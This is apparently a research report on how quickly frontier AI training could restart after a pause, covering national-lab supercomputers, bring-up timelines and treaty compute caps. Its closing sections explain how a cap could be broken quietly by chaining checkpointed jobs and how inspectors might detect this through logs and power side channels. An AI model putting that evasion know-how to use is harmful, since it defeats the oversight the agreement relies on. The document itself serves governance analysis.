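The new machines now belong to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In November 2025, President Trump signed the order that created it. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments, a first group of 278 funded projects, and a consortium with 157 companies and 142 universities.

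| System | Laboratory | Main companies | Processors | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Due in 2026, apparently not yet running |
| Solstice | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Planned, with no published date |
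| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Full deployment due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430 family | Delivery due in 2028, operation in 2029 |

Lux took about twice as long as planned. In October 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that Lux would be working within six months, but it was still not online at the end of July 2026. It joined the TOP500 list in 14th place on 16 November. Four days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

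That report suggests that Equinox was not running. The Department of Energy had said in October 2025 that construction would begin immediately, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave an estimate of the first half of 2026. An undated web page from Argonne National Laboratory describes both Equinox and Solstice as being in the planning stages.

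Solstice is the least certain of the five projects. Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for it, where it will go or exactly what research it is for. Argonne has since answered the question of location, saying that Solstice and Equinox will both be on its campus, with Equinox in an existing computing building. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200 MW system, about five times Aurora's power draw. Argonne's facilities staff have never run anything of that size.

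Los Alamos follows the older pattern, in which the laboratory works with manufacturers years before delivery. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026), the first server with a CPU from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation was due at the laboratory for testing in summer 2026, at least several months before the full machines. Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for advanced systems, says Los Alamos's long collaboration with Nvidia has significantly improved performance on its hardest programs.

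Lockwood doubts that laboratories can still influence the cloud companies through development contracts. A government contract worth $1 million a year means little to a company with annual revenue of $250 billion, and working out how to handle it might cost the company more than that. He concedes that makers of chips and network parts can still make small changes that help science a great deal, which fits the Los Alamos case.

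Genesis may also change what laboratory staff spend their time on. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, the Department of Energy official who leads the programme, disputes claims that his office is diverting research money to it. If money did move from simulation to AI, some staff would presumably move too.

### Who will run them

Public and private roles overlap much more on Lux than on Frontier. AMD is investing in Lux alongside the Department of Energy, and OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge, operates it. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. OLCF reserves the other half for paid access, and AMD will use some of that time for its own development and testing.

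The manufacturers' staff are also taking on work that a centre's user-support staff would normally do. AMD has invited researchers with funded projects to bring it their scientific models and data, and offers to help them choose work that is ready for Lux. Microsoft has promised Genesis $60 million, and Burt reports that $20 million of it will pay for engineering, architecture and deployment support. The rest is credit for Microsoft's cloud.

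Oracle's role is less clear. OLCF announced in 2025 that Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, and Lockwood thinks Equinox will be an Oracle cloud region inside Argonne's own data centre. If so, who gains the experience of running these machines depends on whose engineers respond when a node fails. Most of that experience could go to Oracle's employees, even though the machines are on the laboratories' campuses.

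### What follows if laboratories run AI clusters

Running Lux would give Oak Ridge's staff experience that Frontier does not. Its GPUs run faster with 8-bit numbers, each node has over 24 terabytes of fast local storage, and the nodes communicate over Ultra Ethernet instead of Slingshot. Lux supports both Slurm and Kubernetes, so staff who have used only Slurm on Frontier also have to run Kubernetes.

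Lux's peak speed for training with 8-bit numbers is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. By Epoch AI's method, that is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 7,283 for Frontier, which has about nine times as many GPUs. Counting by 8-bit speed favours Lux, but the comparison still shows how quickly a fairly small AI cluster can overtake an older flagship.

The paid half of Lux is open to companies. The smallest contract is 175,000 node-hours over six months, and OLCF gives the example of a customer who runs jobs on 3,200 GPUs for a total of 18 days. If those GPUs sustained a third of their 8-bit peak, about the share that Frontier's chips reached in Oak Ridge's language-model tests, the contract would provide about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train the larger Apertus model. At that rate, a single job on 3,200 GPUs would pass the illustrative cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two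 days.

Solstice would be a much bigger change. Based on 8-bit speeds, each Blackwell GPU equals roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, so Solstice's 100,000 would equal 230,000 to 250,000 H100s, about a third of Microsoft's Atlanta site as it stood in November. Anyone training one model on all of Solstice, whether they worked for Argonne or Oracle, would have to learn recovery methods like Meta's.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) says that scientists will use Equinox and Solstice to train "new frontier models" for open science with Nvidia's training software. If they do, the laboratories will gain skill in training models as well as in running clusters. But a pause in frontier AI training would then stop part of the laboratories' work, which would make them less of a separate reserve of skill.

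The cluster skills would last better. Staff could keep running simulations and smaller AI models on the same GPUs, networks and schedulers that AI companies use, so they would have less to relearn than Frontier's staff would now. Much of this depends on whether the machines arrive before a pause. In early December 2026, Lux was the only one of the five projects in operation.

### China

China has much the same three kinds of employer, but it relies less on foreign manufacturers. TOP500 lists LineShine's builder as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, another name for the supercomputing centre that houses the machine. LineShine uses a custom processor, the LX2, and a proprietary interconnect, LingQi, so the centre does not have to wait for HPE or Nvidia to diagnose a fault. Export controls on American chips would not interrupt its engineers' practice either.

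The speed of the project suggests real skill. According to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), the second phase of construction ran from April to mid-June 2026 and brought the machine to 92 compute cabinets, with around 47,000 CPUs, and 36 cabinets of network equipment. The core count TOP500 gives for the Linpack run equals exactly 45,360 CPUs, or about 97% of the machine. TOP500 published the result on 23 June, so the engineers must have kept those CPUs working together for 4.5 hours during construction or within days of finishing it.

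LineShine has no GPUs (TechSpot, 2026). Its staff get practice running tens of thousands of processors, a very large network and a power load of about 42 MW, but not handling GPU memory errors, GPU communication libraries or the rapid power swings of a GPU training job. Researchers have trained AI models on it, but the published examples are scientific models, not large language models.

Other Chinese organisations have that experience. The China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer has 45,056 accelerators, and engineers at ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published some of the most detailed accounts of faults in AI clusters. A pause would stop the companies' largest training runs, but the state's machines could continue scientific work. It is hard to tell from outside whether the companies and the state's supercomputer operators exchange staff as often as American companies and laboratories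 do.

LineShine was unannounced before it topped the list, according to TechSpot, and China had stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. Foreign estimates of how many Chinese engineers have run a machine this large are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

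## How long would a practised team need to return to frontier training?

Restart time is the time from the end of a training pause, or from a decision to break it, until frontier training is running again. Nobody has measured it. The nearest thing on record is bring-up, the period from a machine's installation until it runs reliably for its users. The laboratories have documented bring-up fairly well for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan.

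### Three exascale bring-ups

Oak Ridge ordered Frontier in November 2018 and received the first hardware in September 2021, according to the laboratory-side timeline in Rogers's *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?* The machine ran Linpack at 1.1 exaflop/s in May 2022. *Frontier Status and Updates* (Melesse Vergara, 2023) dates the machine's acceptance to December 2022 and its opening to all of the facility's user programmes to 5 April 2023, 19 months after the first delivery.

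The network seems to have been the main trouble. Nobody had run Slingshot at that scale, and insideHPC's *OLCF’s Doug Kothe on Pushing Frontier Across the Exascale Line* (2022) reports that getting it to work correctly took several months of tinkering. insideHPC's *Oak Ridge* (2022) reports that as late as March 2022, Oak Ridge was promising full user operations on 1 January 2023. The opening came three months late even by that date. Engineers were also still tuning Frontier after its record run, raising its Linpack speed by 92 petaflop/s, about 8%, between May and November 2022.

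Argonne planned Aurora for 2018, but Intel discontinued the Xeon Phi processors in the original design. Delays in Intel's 7-nanometre manufacturing then pushed the redesigned machine to 2021 and later to 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* reports. All 10,624 of Aurora's blades, each holding one node, were in place by June 2023 (HPCwire's *Aurora’s 10,624 Blades in Place as Exascale System Nears Completion* (2023)).

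Five months later, half of Aurora ran Linpack at 585 petaflop/s. In May 2024, 87% of the machine exceeded one exaflop/s. When a reporter asked Intel about the delay, the company cited hardware failures, software bugs, cooling malfunctions, power supplies, unstable networking, environmental factors and operational errors (Tom's Hardware's *Intel-powered Aurora supercomputer fails to dethrone AMD-powered Frontier on Top500 list, again*). ALCF, the Argonne facility that runs Aurora, finished acceptance testing in December 2024 and opened the machine in January 2025.

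Livermore began receiving parts of El Capitan in July 2023, according to insideHPC's *El Capitan Supercomputer Installation at Livermore Has Begun* (2023). The compute blades arrived between March and May 2024, according to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025). Administrators got access in June, and Livermore accepted the machine in October. It ran on an unclassified network until March 2025, when staff moved it to the classified network for weapons work.

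| Machine | Hardware arrives | Linpack result | Acceptance | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | September 2021 (first delivery) | May 2022 | December 2022 | April 2023 |
| Aurora | June 2023 (last blade) | May 2024, on 87% of nodes | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| El Capitan | July 2023 (first parts), May 2024 (last blade) | November 2024 | October 2024 | March 2025 (classified) |

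El Capitan took 20 months from the first parts, about as long as Frontier. El Capitan took 10 months from the last blade, and Aurora took 19. The second count is more useful for a restart because it leaves out the wait for deliveries.

El Capitan probably went faster because its manufacturers had practised on Frontier, which has the same Slingshot network and an earlier generation of AMD GPU. Livermore's staff had much less to build on. Their previous flagship, Sierra, had IBM CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and an InfiniBand network, according to the laboratory's website. HPE also built Aurora with Slingshot, but that went slowly. The obvious difference is that Aurora was the first large deployment of Intel's first GPU for data centres. Three machines are too few to separate these causes confidently.

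### Colossus and other fast builds

xAI and Nvidia built the first Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Those figures come from NVIDIA (2024), which sold xAI the GPUs and the network. The announcement does not give the number of GPUs in that first training job. Epoch AI estimates that the site had the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September, so the first job may well have used only part of the machine.

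Colossus 2 also went up quickly. Epoch AI's records for the site start in February 2025 and show no computing capacity on 8 September, then 280,000 H100-equivalents on 19 October.

Other commercial sites were slower. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, and Epoch AI records no capacity there until April 2026. The largest sites generally go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. When Epoch AI has to guess the time from a finished roof to the first working computers, it assumes 150 days.

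Buying commercial hardware doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will build quickly. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) promised to build Oak Ridge's Lux "at record speeds", but the cluster reached the TOP500 list more than a year after that announcement, with about 4% as many GPUs as the first Colossus.

### Why the speeds differ

Part of the gap between xAI's 19 days and Frontier's 19 months comes from measuring to different endpoints. xAI's period ended when one program started, while Frontier's ended when the machine was open to more than 1,200 users, a figure from ORNL's *Exascale blastoff*. The closest Frontier equivalent to xAI's endpoint is the first successful Linpack run, which came eight months after the first delivery, still more than ten times as long as xAI's 19 days.

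New parts explain much of the rest. Colossus used Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and Microsoft's Eagle, built from H100s of the same generation, was on the TOP500 list before Colossus existed, so other customers had already found many of the faults. Frontier and Aurora had GPUs or networks that nobody had run at close to that scale.

Size does not explain the difference. Aurora has about 64,000 GPUs, fewer than the first Colossus, along with 85,000 network cards and 5,600 switches.

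Spending more can save time, mostly in preparing the building. The hall Oak Ridge chose for Frontier had 15 MW of power available, while the planned limit for the new machine was 40 MW. Rogers describes two new 13,800-volt lines along a 2.2-mile route, with crews working around the mating and nursery seasons of a local bat. That work could begin in 2018, three years before delivery, because the laboratory had already fixed the power and cooling limits in its request to manufacturers. A company losing hundreds of thousands of dollars for every idle hour has more reason to pay for a faster option, such as the temporary gas turbines at the Colossus campus.

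Acceptance rules also add months. Before Livermore could certify El Capitan as ready, HPE had to run a suite of benchmarks including climate, fluid-flow and neural-network programs. The laboratory also had to demonstrate at least three of its own unclassified codes, write user documentation and pass a review by three weapons laboratories. Aurora's contract set a target speed above Frontier's, but Aurora passed acceptance with a listed Linpack score below Frontier's. Either the target was not a condition of acceptance or somebody relaxed it, which fits Lockwood's view that the tests were partly for show.

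Supporting many users multiplies the software work on a scientific supercomputer, while a training cluster needs only one program to work. Aurora's first users brought 19 early science projects and 15 from the Exascale Computing Project, with code written in several programming systems.

A team restarting frontier training would be closer to xAI's position than to Oak Ridge's, because it would have one user and no acceptance committee. It might also have proven parts, depending on how long the pause had lasted.

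### The steps of a restart

The estimates below assume that cloud companies kept running existing AI models on large clusters during the pause, that scientific centres ran normally, and that the goal is a single training job on about 100,000 GPUs. A restart then has five steps.

There is less evidence about **gathering staff** than about any other step. Scientific centres would have kept their cluster engineers, but the people who design models and monitor their training would have moved to other work, some within weeks. One indication of how quickly such groups dissolve is that nearly all the Swiss engineers on the first Apertus campaign were still on the next one about a year later.

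Teams lose more people over longer periods. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) thanks eleven people, nearly all postdoctoral researchers, who helped prepare early science projects for the Aurora supercomputer but did not stay at Argonne. These projects ran for several years without a pause. After a one-year pause, most of a training team could probably return in the one to three months it takes to change jobs. After a ten-year pause, a company would have to train many people who had never done the work.

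Practice on scientific supercomputers helps most with recommissioning the hardware. Allen and colleagues report that Aurora's failure rates are in line with those of recent large AI training systems, so its staff meet faults about as often as AI engineers do. Aurora's software records every fault, repair and part in one database. When a node fails repeatedly, rules based on past failures determine whether to run diagnostics, repair it remotely or open a ticket to replace a part. To find chips that silently give wrong answers, staff run programs whose results should match to the last bit. These tests run while nodes are idle or under maintenance, and a random selection runs before every job.

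A cloud cluster that had spent the pause answering users' requests would have working GPUs, but few jobs would have used its fast network from end to end. Argonne has a routine for checking such a network. Ibeid and colleagues used their network tests to choose which of Aurora's nodes took part in record attempts. A restarting team could run similar tests and begin training on the healthy part of its cluster, much as Aurora's engineers used half the machine in 2023.

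Goto and colleagues warn that network speed still varied between runs after such tests. A few weeks seems enough for a cluster already in service, judging by the 19 days xAI took with new racks. For a new generation of chips, the better guides are El Capitan, which took five months from last blade to acceptance, and Frontier, which took eight months from first delivery to Linpack.

**Porting and testing the software** takes much longer when the chips are new to the team. Even on a machine they knew, the Apertus 1.5 team spent their first weeks getting the software ready. On new GPUs the work can take years. Argonne spent three years tracking how its early projects' programs ran on Intel's GPUs. By autumn 2024, 16 of the 19 projects had passed a review in which they ran on at least 2,000 nodes. This timescale is an upper limit for AI training, because a company has one main program to port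 and the chip's manufacturer usually does much of the work.

Teams can start early on a small copy of the machine. Oak Ridge gave Frontier's first users a test system called Crusher, with the same parts, more than a year before Frontier opened. Scientific centres also face some of the problems of starting very large jobs. When thousands of nodes load the same Python files at once, they can overwhelm shared storage. Livermore now runs a tool on El Capitan by default that copies the files to each node's own drive. LeGendre and Bertsch say the tool's developers also tuned it for AI work.

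**Small trials** come next. The team checks that small models learn as expected and picks settings for the large one. The Apertus project's core campaign took about eight months, including five of training, which leaves about three for small trials and other preparation. A big machine can run many trials at once. One of Aurora's image-recognition benchmarks used 9,918 nodes, with 171 for each training job, which works out to 58 separate jobs. Trials like these would keep a team in practice during a pause, since a compute cap would allow them.

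**Starting the long run** is the last step, and it may take several attempts. Early Apertus runs restarted often, and a new machine usually fails more at first. Aurora's score on the mixed-precision benchmark rose from 10.6 to 11.6 exaflop/s between May and November 2024 on about the same share of its nodes, so even a record-setting machine may still be some way from its best. The team's restart time ends when the run is stable, months before the model is finished.

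### One year, five years and ten years

The ranges in the table are rough estimates in months, based on the bring-up records, the Apertus campaigns and a good deal of judgement. No published study supplies them. Staff and hardware can be prepared at the same time, so the total counts only the slower of the two.

| Step | One-year pause | Five-year pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather staff | 0.5–3 | 2–6 | 6–12 |
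| Recommission hardware | 0.5–1.5 | 2–8 | 3–19 |
| Port and test software | 0.5–1 | 2–6 | 3–9 |
| Run small trials | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |
| Start the long run | 0.5–1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| **Total** | **2.5–7** | **7–20** | **13–37** |
| Total if staff, software and trials were ready in advance | 1–2.5 | 3–10 | 4–22 |

After one year, the hardware and software would be almost unchanged, so the estimate depends mostly on people. If a company had kept its training team together on other work, the upper end of the estimate would fall from 7 months to about 5.5. If a rival had hired away the few people who understood the training code, the return might take longer than 7 months.

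After five years away from frontier training, a team's restart time would depend most on its chips. Frontier received its first hardware more than five years ago and is still the third-fastest machine on the TOP500 list, so well-kept accelerators can last that long. A company that had kept its old cluster and software in working order might need 5.5 to 13 months instead of 7 to 20. But cloud companies would have good reason to replace their GPUs during those five years, since newer ones answer users' requests more cheaply. Nobody would have trained a large model on the replacements, so faults that appear only when tens of thousands of chips work in step would first show up during the restart, as they did for Lockwood's colleagues at Microsoft.

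After ten years, there might no longer be a suitable machine. Serving existing models takes far smaller groups of GPUs than training does, so a company that had bought hardware only to serve them might have to install a network that joins 100,000 GPUs. The upper end of the hardware range, 19 months, is the time Aurora took from the installation of its last blade to its opening to general users. If suitable clusters did exist, the upper end of the total would fall from 37 months to 30. Having to build the site on empty land could add up to two years.

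Staff at scientific centres would be more practised than those at the companies at making a new machine work, though mostly for simulations. Oak Ridge installed new flagship machines in 2012, 2017 and 2021, and the next is due in 2028. A ten-year pause would include one to three such installations at a centre like Oak Ridge, each with unfamiliar processors.

The bottom row matters for anyone who plans to break a pause. A compute cap would allow small trials and software work, and a company could keep its team on the payroll, so most of the remaining delay would come from the hardware. The cap would also permit network tests, which involve very little arithmetic, but a company would have to turn away paying customers to run them across a whole cluster.

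### What AI assistants would remember

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if the true share is much lower, the trend suggests that some of a training team's skill is already stored in the models' parameters.

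If existing models stayed in use during a pause, the know-how they hold would remain available even as engineers retired or changed jobs. An engineer returning after five years could ask an AI assistant how to choose a checkpoint interval, why a collective operation stalls at scale, or how to split a model across racks. If a company had kept the logs of its old runs, its own model could probably use them and the company's code to answer much more specific questions than a public model could.

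AI assistants would shorten some steps more than others. If they halved the time needed to port software, which is mostly reading, writing and testing code, the five-year estimate would fall from 7–20 months to 6–17. In the ten-year case, they might also halve the time needed to gather and train staff, because newcomers could learn from them and a smaller team might be enough. That would reduce the total from 13–37 months to roughly 9–33. The saving is about four and a half months at either end, which is a third of the lower figure but only an eighth of the upper one. Much of the upper figure is the wait for a new machine to work, and assistants can't do the physical work involved, such as replacing faulty cables or building power lines.

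Stored knowledge is less useful on new hardware. Lockwood's *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* describes undocumented errors that no automatic tool could deal with, but that was before models could lead research. A current model might work out the cause of an unfamiliar fault, but it would still need time on the full machine to test its ideas, and Aurora's engineers seldom got that time.

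Halving is also only a guess. The assistants might do much better, particularly at software, and nobody has timed a team that used them to restart a large training run after a long break.

### The weapons laboratories after 1992

The United States has already tried to preserve a skill with supercomputers. After it stopped nuclear tests in 1992, it paid for a series of machines on which weapons scientists could simulate what they could no longer test. One was ASCI Q, on which researchers studied how small random delays slow a large computer. The latest is El Capitan. Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online* describes its purpose as securing the stockpile without underground tests, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says it will also support two warheads under development, the W87-1 and W93.

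Experts have generally judged that the programme preserved the ability to maintain existing weapons. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that refurbishment could extend the warheads' lives by decades with no expected loss of confidence in them. It helped that the programme's scientists could check their simulations against data from more than 1,000 past tests.

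The weapons agency lost some skills that its computing work did not exercise. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish one type of warhead. The agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. Los Alamos later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised at the time, so no manual could have mentioned it.

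The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had warned about this kind of loss in 1995. After interviewing weapons designers, they argued that much of the designers' judgement came from making predictions and seeing whether tests confirmed them. They thought this knowledge could disappear if a generation of designers never got to test its predictions.

AI developers would have one advantage over weapons designers, because they could keep training models below the cap and checking their predictions, while the weapons laboratories could not set off smaller bombs. How much that helps depends on how well small runs predict large ones, and small runs gave the Apertus team misleading results before the first Apertus 1.5 run.

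## What would an agreement have to decide about scientific supercomputers?

How much practice engineers got during a pause would depend on the agreement's wording. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt frontier training, possibly for decades.

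### The MIRI draft

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. Runs in between would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers would have to open their code and training data to inspection. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, subject to a veto by either government. In a parallel version on the website If Anyone Builds It, exceptions need a two-thirds vote, and 30 days without a response from the inspecting agency normally counts as approval.

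All these limits apply to training, which the draft defines as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, so a climate simulation could use any amount of computation.

Some of the AI work that scientific centres have already done would have broken the limits. Apertus used almost seven times the compute that the cap allows. Apertus 1.5 continued training existing models, so it would probably fall under the lower ceiling and exceed it ninefold. The brain-tissue models trained on JUPITER and the small Mula model trained on Aurora would have needed the inspectors' approval. Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter test on Frontier used at most about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so nobody would have had to report it.

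The draft would cover scientific machines mainly because of their hardware. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents and accept monitoring of it, and the draft's examples include "every supercomputer". By the draft's 16-bit measure, eleven of Frontier's nodes or five of El Capitan's would exceed that threshold. It is less clear whether the draft would cover LineShine, which has no GPUs, because the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. But Scher and colleagues want to monitor any chips above the threshold that could train AI, and 66 of LineShine's CPUs would exceed it.

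MIRI has since added a memory test, explained in its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster now also counts if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. The aim is to stop someone from training a model over the internet on thousands of clusters that are each too small to report. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of doing this and requires five times as many sites. It would take only three Frontier nodes to exceed the memory limit, compared with eleven for the computing limit. Older scientific GPUs have a lot of memory for their speed, so the new test would probably bring in some small university clusters that the original one missed.

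Registration would also complicate repairs. Owners would have to update their chip inventory at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Frontier loses four or five nodes a day. Most of those failures don't mean a dead GPU, but sending a dead GPU back to AMD would require 14 days' notice.

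### What the draft means for research and staff

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. They would encourage climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery.

Most cluster skills seem to fall outside these restrictions. Choosing a checkpoint interval or finding a bad cable does not make a model more capable. Some work would need a ruling, such as the project that trained one language model across three sites, which is a form of distributed training. Meta's method of continuing a run without the failed GPUs might also need one, since it makes the largest runs much cheaper.

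The restriction on chip design would affect scientific centres more. The GPUs in flagship supercomputers are AI chips, so laboratories would stop getting better chips once manufacturers had delivered their existing designs. Staff would also get less practice at making unfamiliar hardware work, which would otherwise be one of their main advantages over AI companies after a long pause.

The draft would let the coalition interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or in neighbouring areas, and track where they lived and worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That estimate doesn't include the people who run scientific supercomputers. The Swiss engineers who worked on Apertus would presumably qualify for tracking, but it's unclear whether a network engineer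 at Oak Ridge would.

One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. National laboratories would be an obvious place to offer similar jobs to AI engineers whose work had stopped. This would give the engineers less reason to join a secret project, but it would also put people who know how to train large models next to some of the largest government machines.

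### How fast a scientific machine could break the cap

At their mixed-precision benchmark speeds, Frontier would reach the cap in about 24 hours and El Capitan in about 17. Training is slower than the benchmark, and at the speed per chip that Oak Ridge measured on its largest model, Frontier would need about 60 hours, or three days with failures and checkpoints included. No comparable measurement exists for El Capitan, but it would need about 31 hours if it matched the rate per H100-equivalent, including stoppages, that Alps sustained during the Apertus run.

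| Machine | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban begins) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 18 minutes | 31 hours | 4 months |
| Frontier | 36 minutes | 3 days | 10 months |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that speeds measured on a few thousand accelerators would hold across the whole machine. But even at a quarter of the speed, El Capitan would reach the cap in about five days and Frontier in about twelve. A laboratory with an exascale machine therefore has the hardware to break the cap and the staff to keep the run going, though it may have to find people with model skill elsewhere.

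A training run just over the cap would not produce a frontier model. Scher and colleagues set the cap a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Catching up with the leading companies would take a far larger run, and a government that gave El Capitan to one job for four months would have to explain the interruption to its weapons simulations.

The margin could shrink, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, and they want to restrict research partly to stop this. If the trend continued anyway and the coalition lowered the cap to match, the cap would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. El Capitan could reach that in under eight minutes.

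### What each choice would cost science

Exempting scientific supercomputers would not hinder science, but governments could abuse the exemption. Argonne's planned Solstice would be a scientific supercomputer with as many GPUs as the first Colossus. Any government that wanted to keep an AI cluster out of the agreement could build it on a national laboratory's campus.

Restricting the hardware would rely less on inspectors. The MIRI draft would let the coalition limit the precision of a chip's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. Even if El Capitan could use only 64-bit numbers, it would reach the cap in less than a week at its Linpack speed. The restriction would remove most of the machine's value for AI research, but scientists would also lose its faster low-precision arithmetic.

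Limiting the size of jobs would restrict scientific work even more. To make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP last a year on Frontier, staff would have to limit each job to about 65 nodes, or to about 790 to make it last a month. Both limits are below the 1,882 nodes used by the smallest of Oak Ridge's "capability" jobs.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build limits into the chips themselves. One version would stop a chip after a licensed number of operations until an authority renewed the licence. A simple counter would count operations for scientific simulation and AI training alike. At its Linpack speed, Frontier would use up an allowance of 10²⁴ operations in about nine days. Even if real programs ran several times slower, the laboratory would have to renew the licence every month or two to keep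 running climate simulations.

A more elaborate design would attach to each model a record of the computation used to train it, so that simulations would not count. This needs secure hardware that does not yet exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the research to take several years. They also consider slowing the connections between chips, but point out that newer methods can train a model with about a hundredth of the bandwidth earlier ones needed. A simulation that sends data across the whole machine at every step can't work around a slow network as easily, so this limit could hinder scientists more than it hinders someone training a model in violation of the agreement.

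An earlier treaty draft, by Miotti and Wasil in 2023, has the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and explicitly covers military as well as civilian AI. Governments would report large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft leaves inspection rules to later negotiation and has no separate provision for scientific machines. It counts 32-bit operations, although most frontier training uses shorter numbers. The MIRI draft avoids arguments about number length by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. If it converts by length, a scientific model trained with 32-bit numbers would reach the cap after half as many operations as one trained with 16-bit numbers.

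Registering and monitoring the machines would preserve most of the science, but would require foreign inspectors and a lot of paperwork. Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER already serve outside researchers and could probably accommodate this. El Capitan could not do so easily, because under the standard rules Livermore would have to show Chinese inspectors its classified training data for any full-machine training run longer than about 18 minutes.

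The MIRI draft would allow automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, but it would also require stricter monitoring at sites more likely to be used for AI. El Capitan ranks high on both sensitivity and likelihood of AI use. Banning all but the smallest AI training runs there might be the only workable answer, and inspectors would still need some way to check the ban.

Joint operation would go further than monitoring, because engineers from several governments would decide together what runs on the machine. It might suit an open machine, but no weapons laboratory would accept it for its main computer. It would also teach engineers from more countries how to run an exascale system, which is a drawback if the aim is to keep the reserve of skill small.

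### Can inspectors tell a simulation from a training run?

Scheduler logs would be an easy place for inspectors to start. A Frontier node can perform at most about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour, so a job needs at least 1,800 node-hours to reach 10²² FLOP. The average job in Frontier's two main programmes in 2024 used at most 188 node-hours. Frontier also limits jobs to 12 hours, so no single job can reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even at peak speed.

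A team could break the cap without changing the rules only by running a chain of jobs, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint. That would take about 26 jobs of 12 hours each on a fifth of the machine. The total of roughly 600,000 node-hours is about 1% of what the two programmes used in 2024, so the chain might look like one busy research project in the logs, and inspectors would need to know what the jobs were doing.

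Power measurements can help show what kind of work a GPU is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 GPU ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models new to it. Training was recognizable partly by the moment in each step when the GPU updates the model's parameters.

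If a 3% error rate applied to each of the 331,640 jobs in the Frontier study, inspectors would have about 10,000 wrong answers to deal with, or 27 a day. Checking only the jobs that used at least a fifth of the machine for an hour or more would cut this to one or two a day, since there were at most about 18,300 of them. The error rate on a real supercomputer could be quite different, because the test covered 25 programs on one GPU and Frontier's users run far more programs than that.

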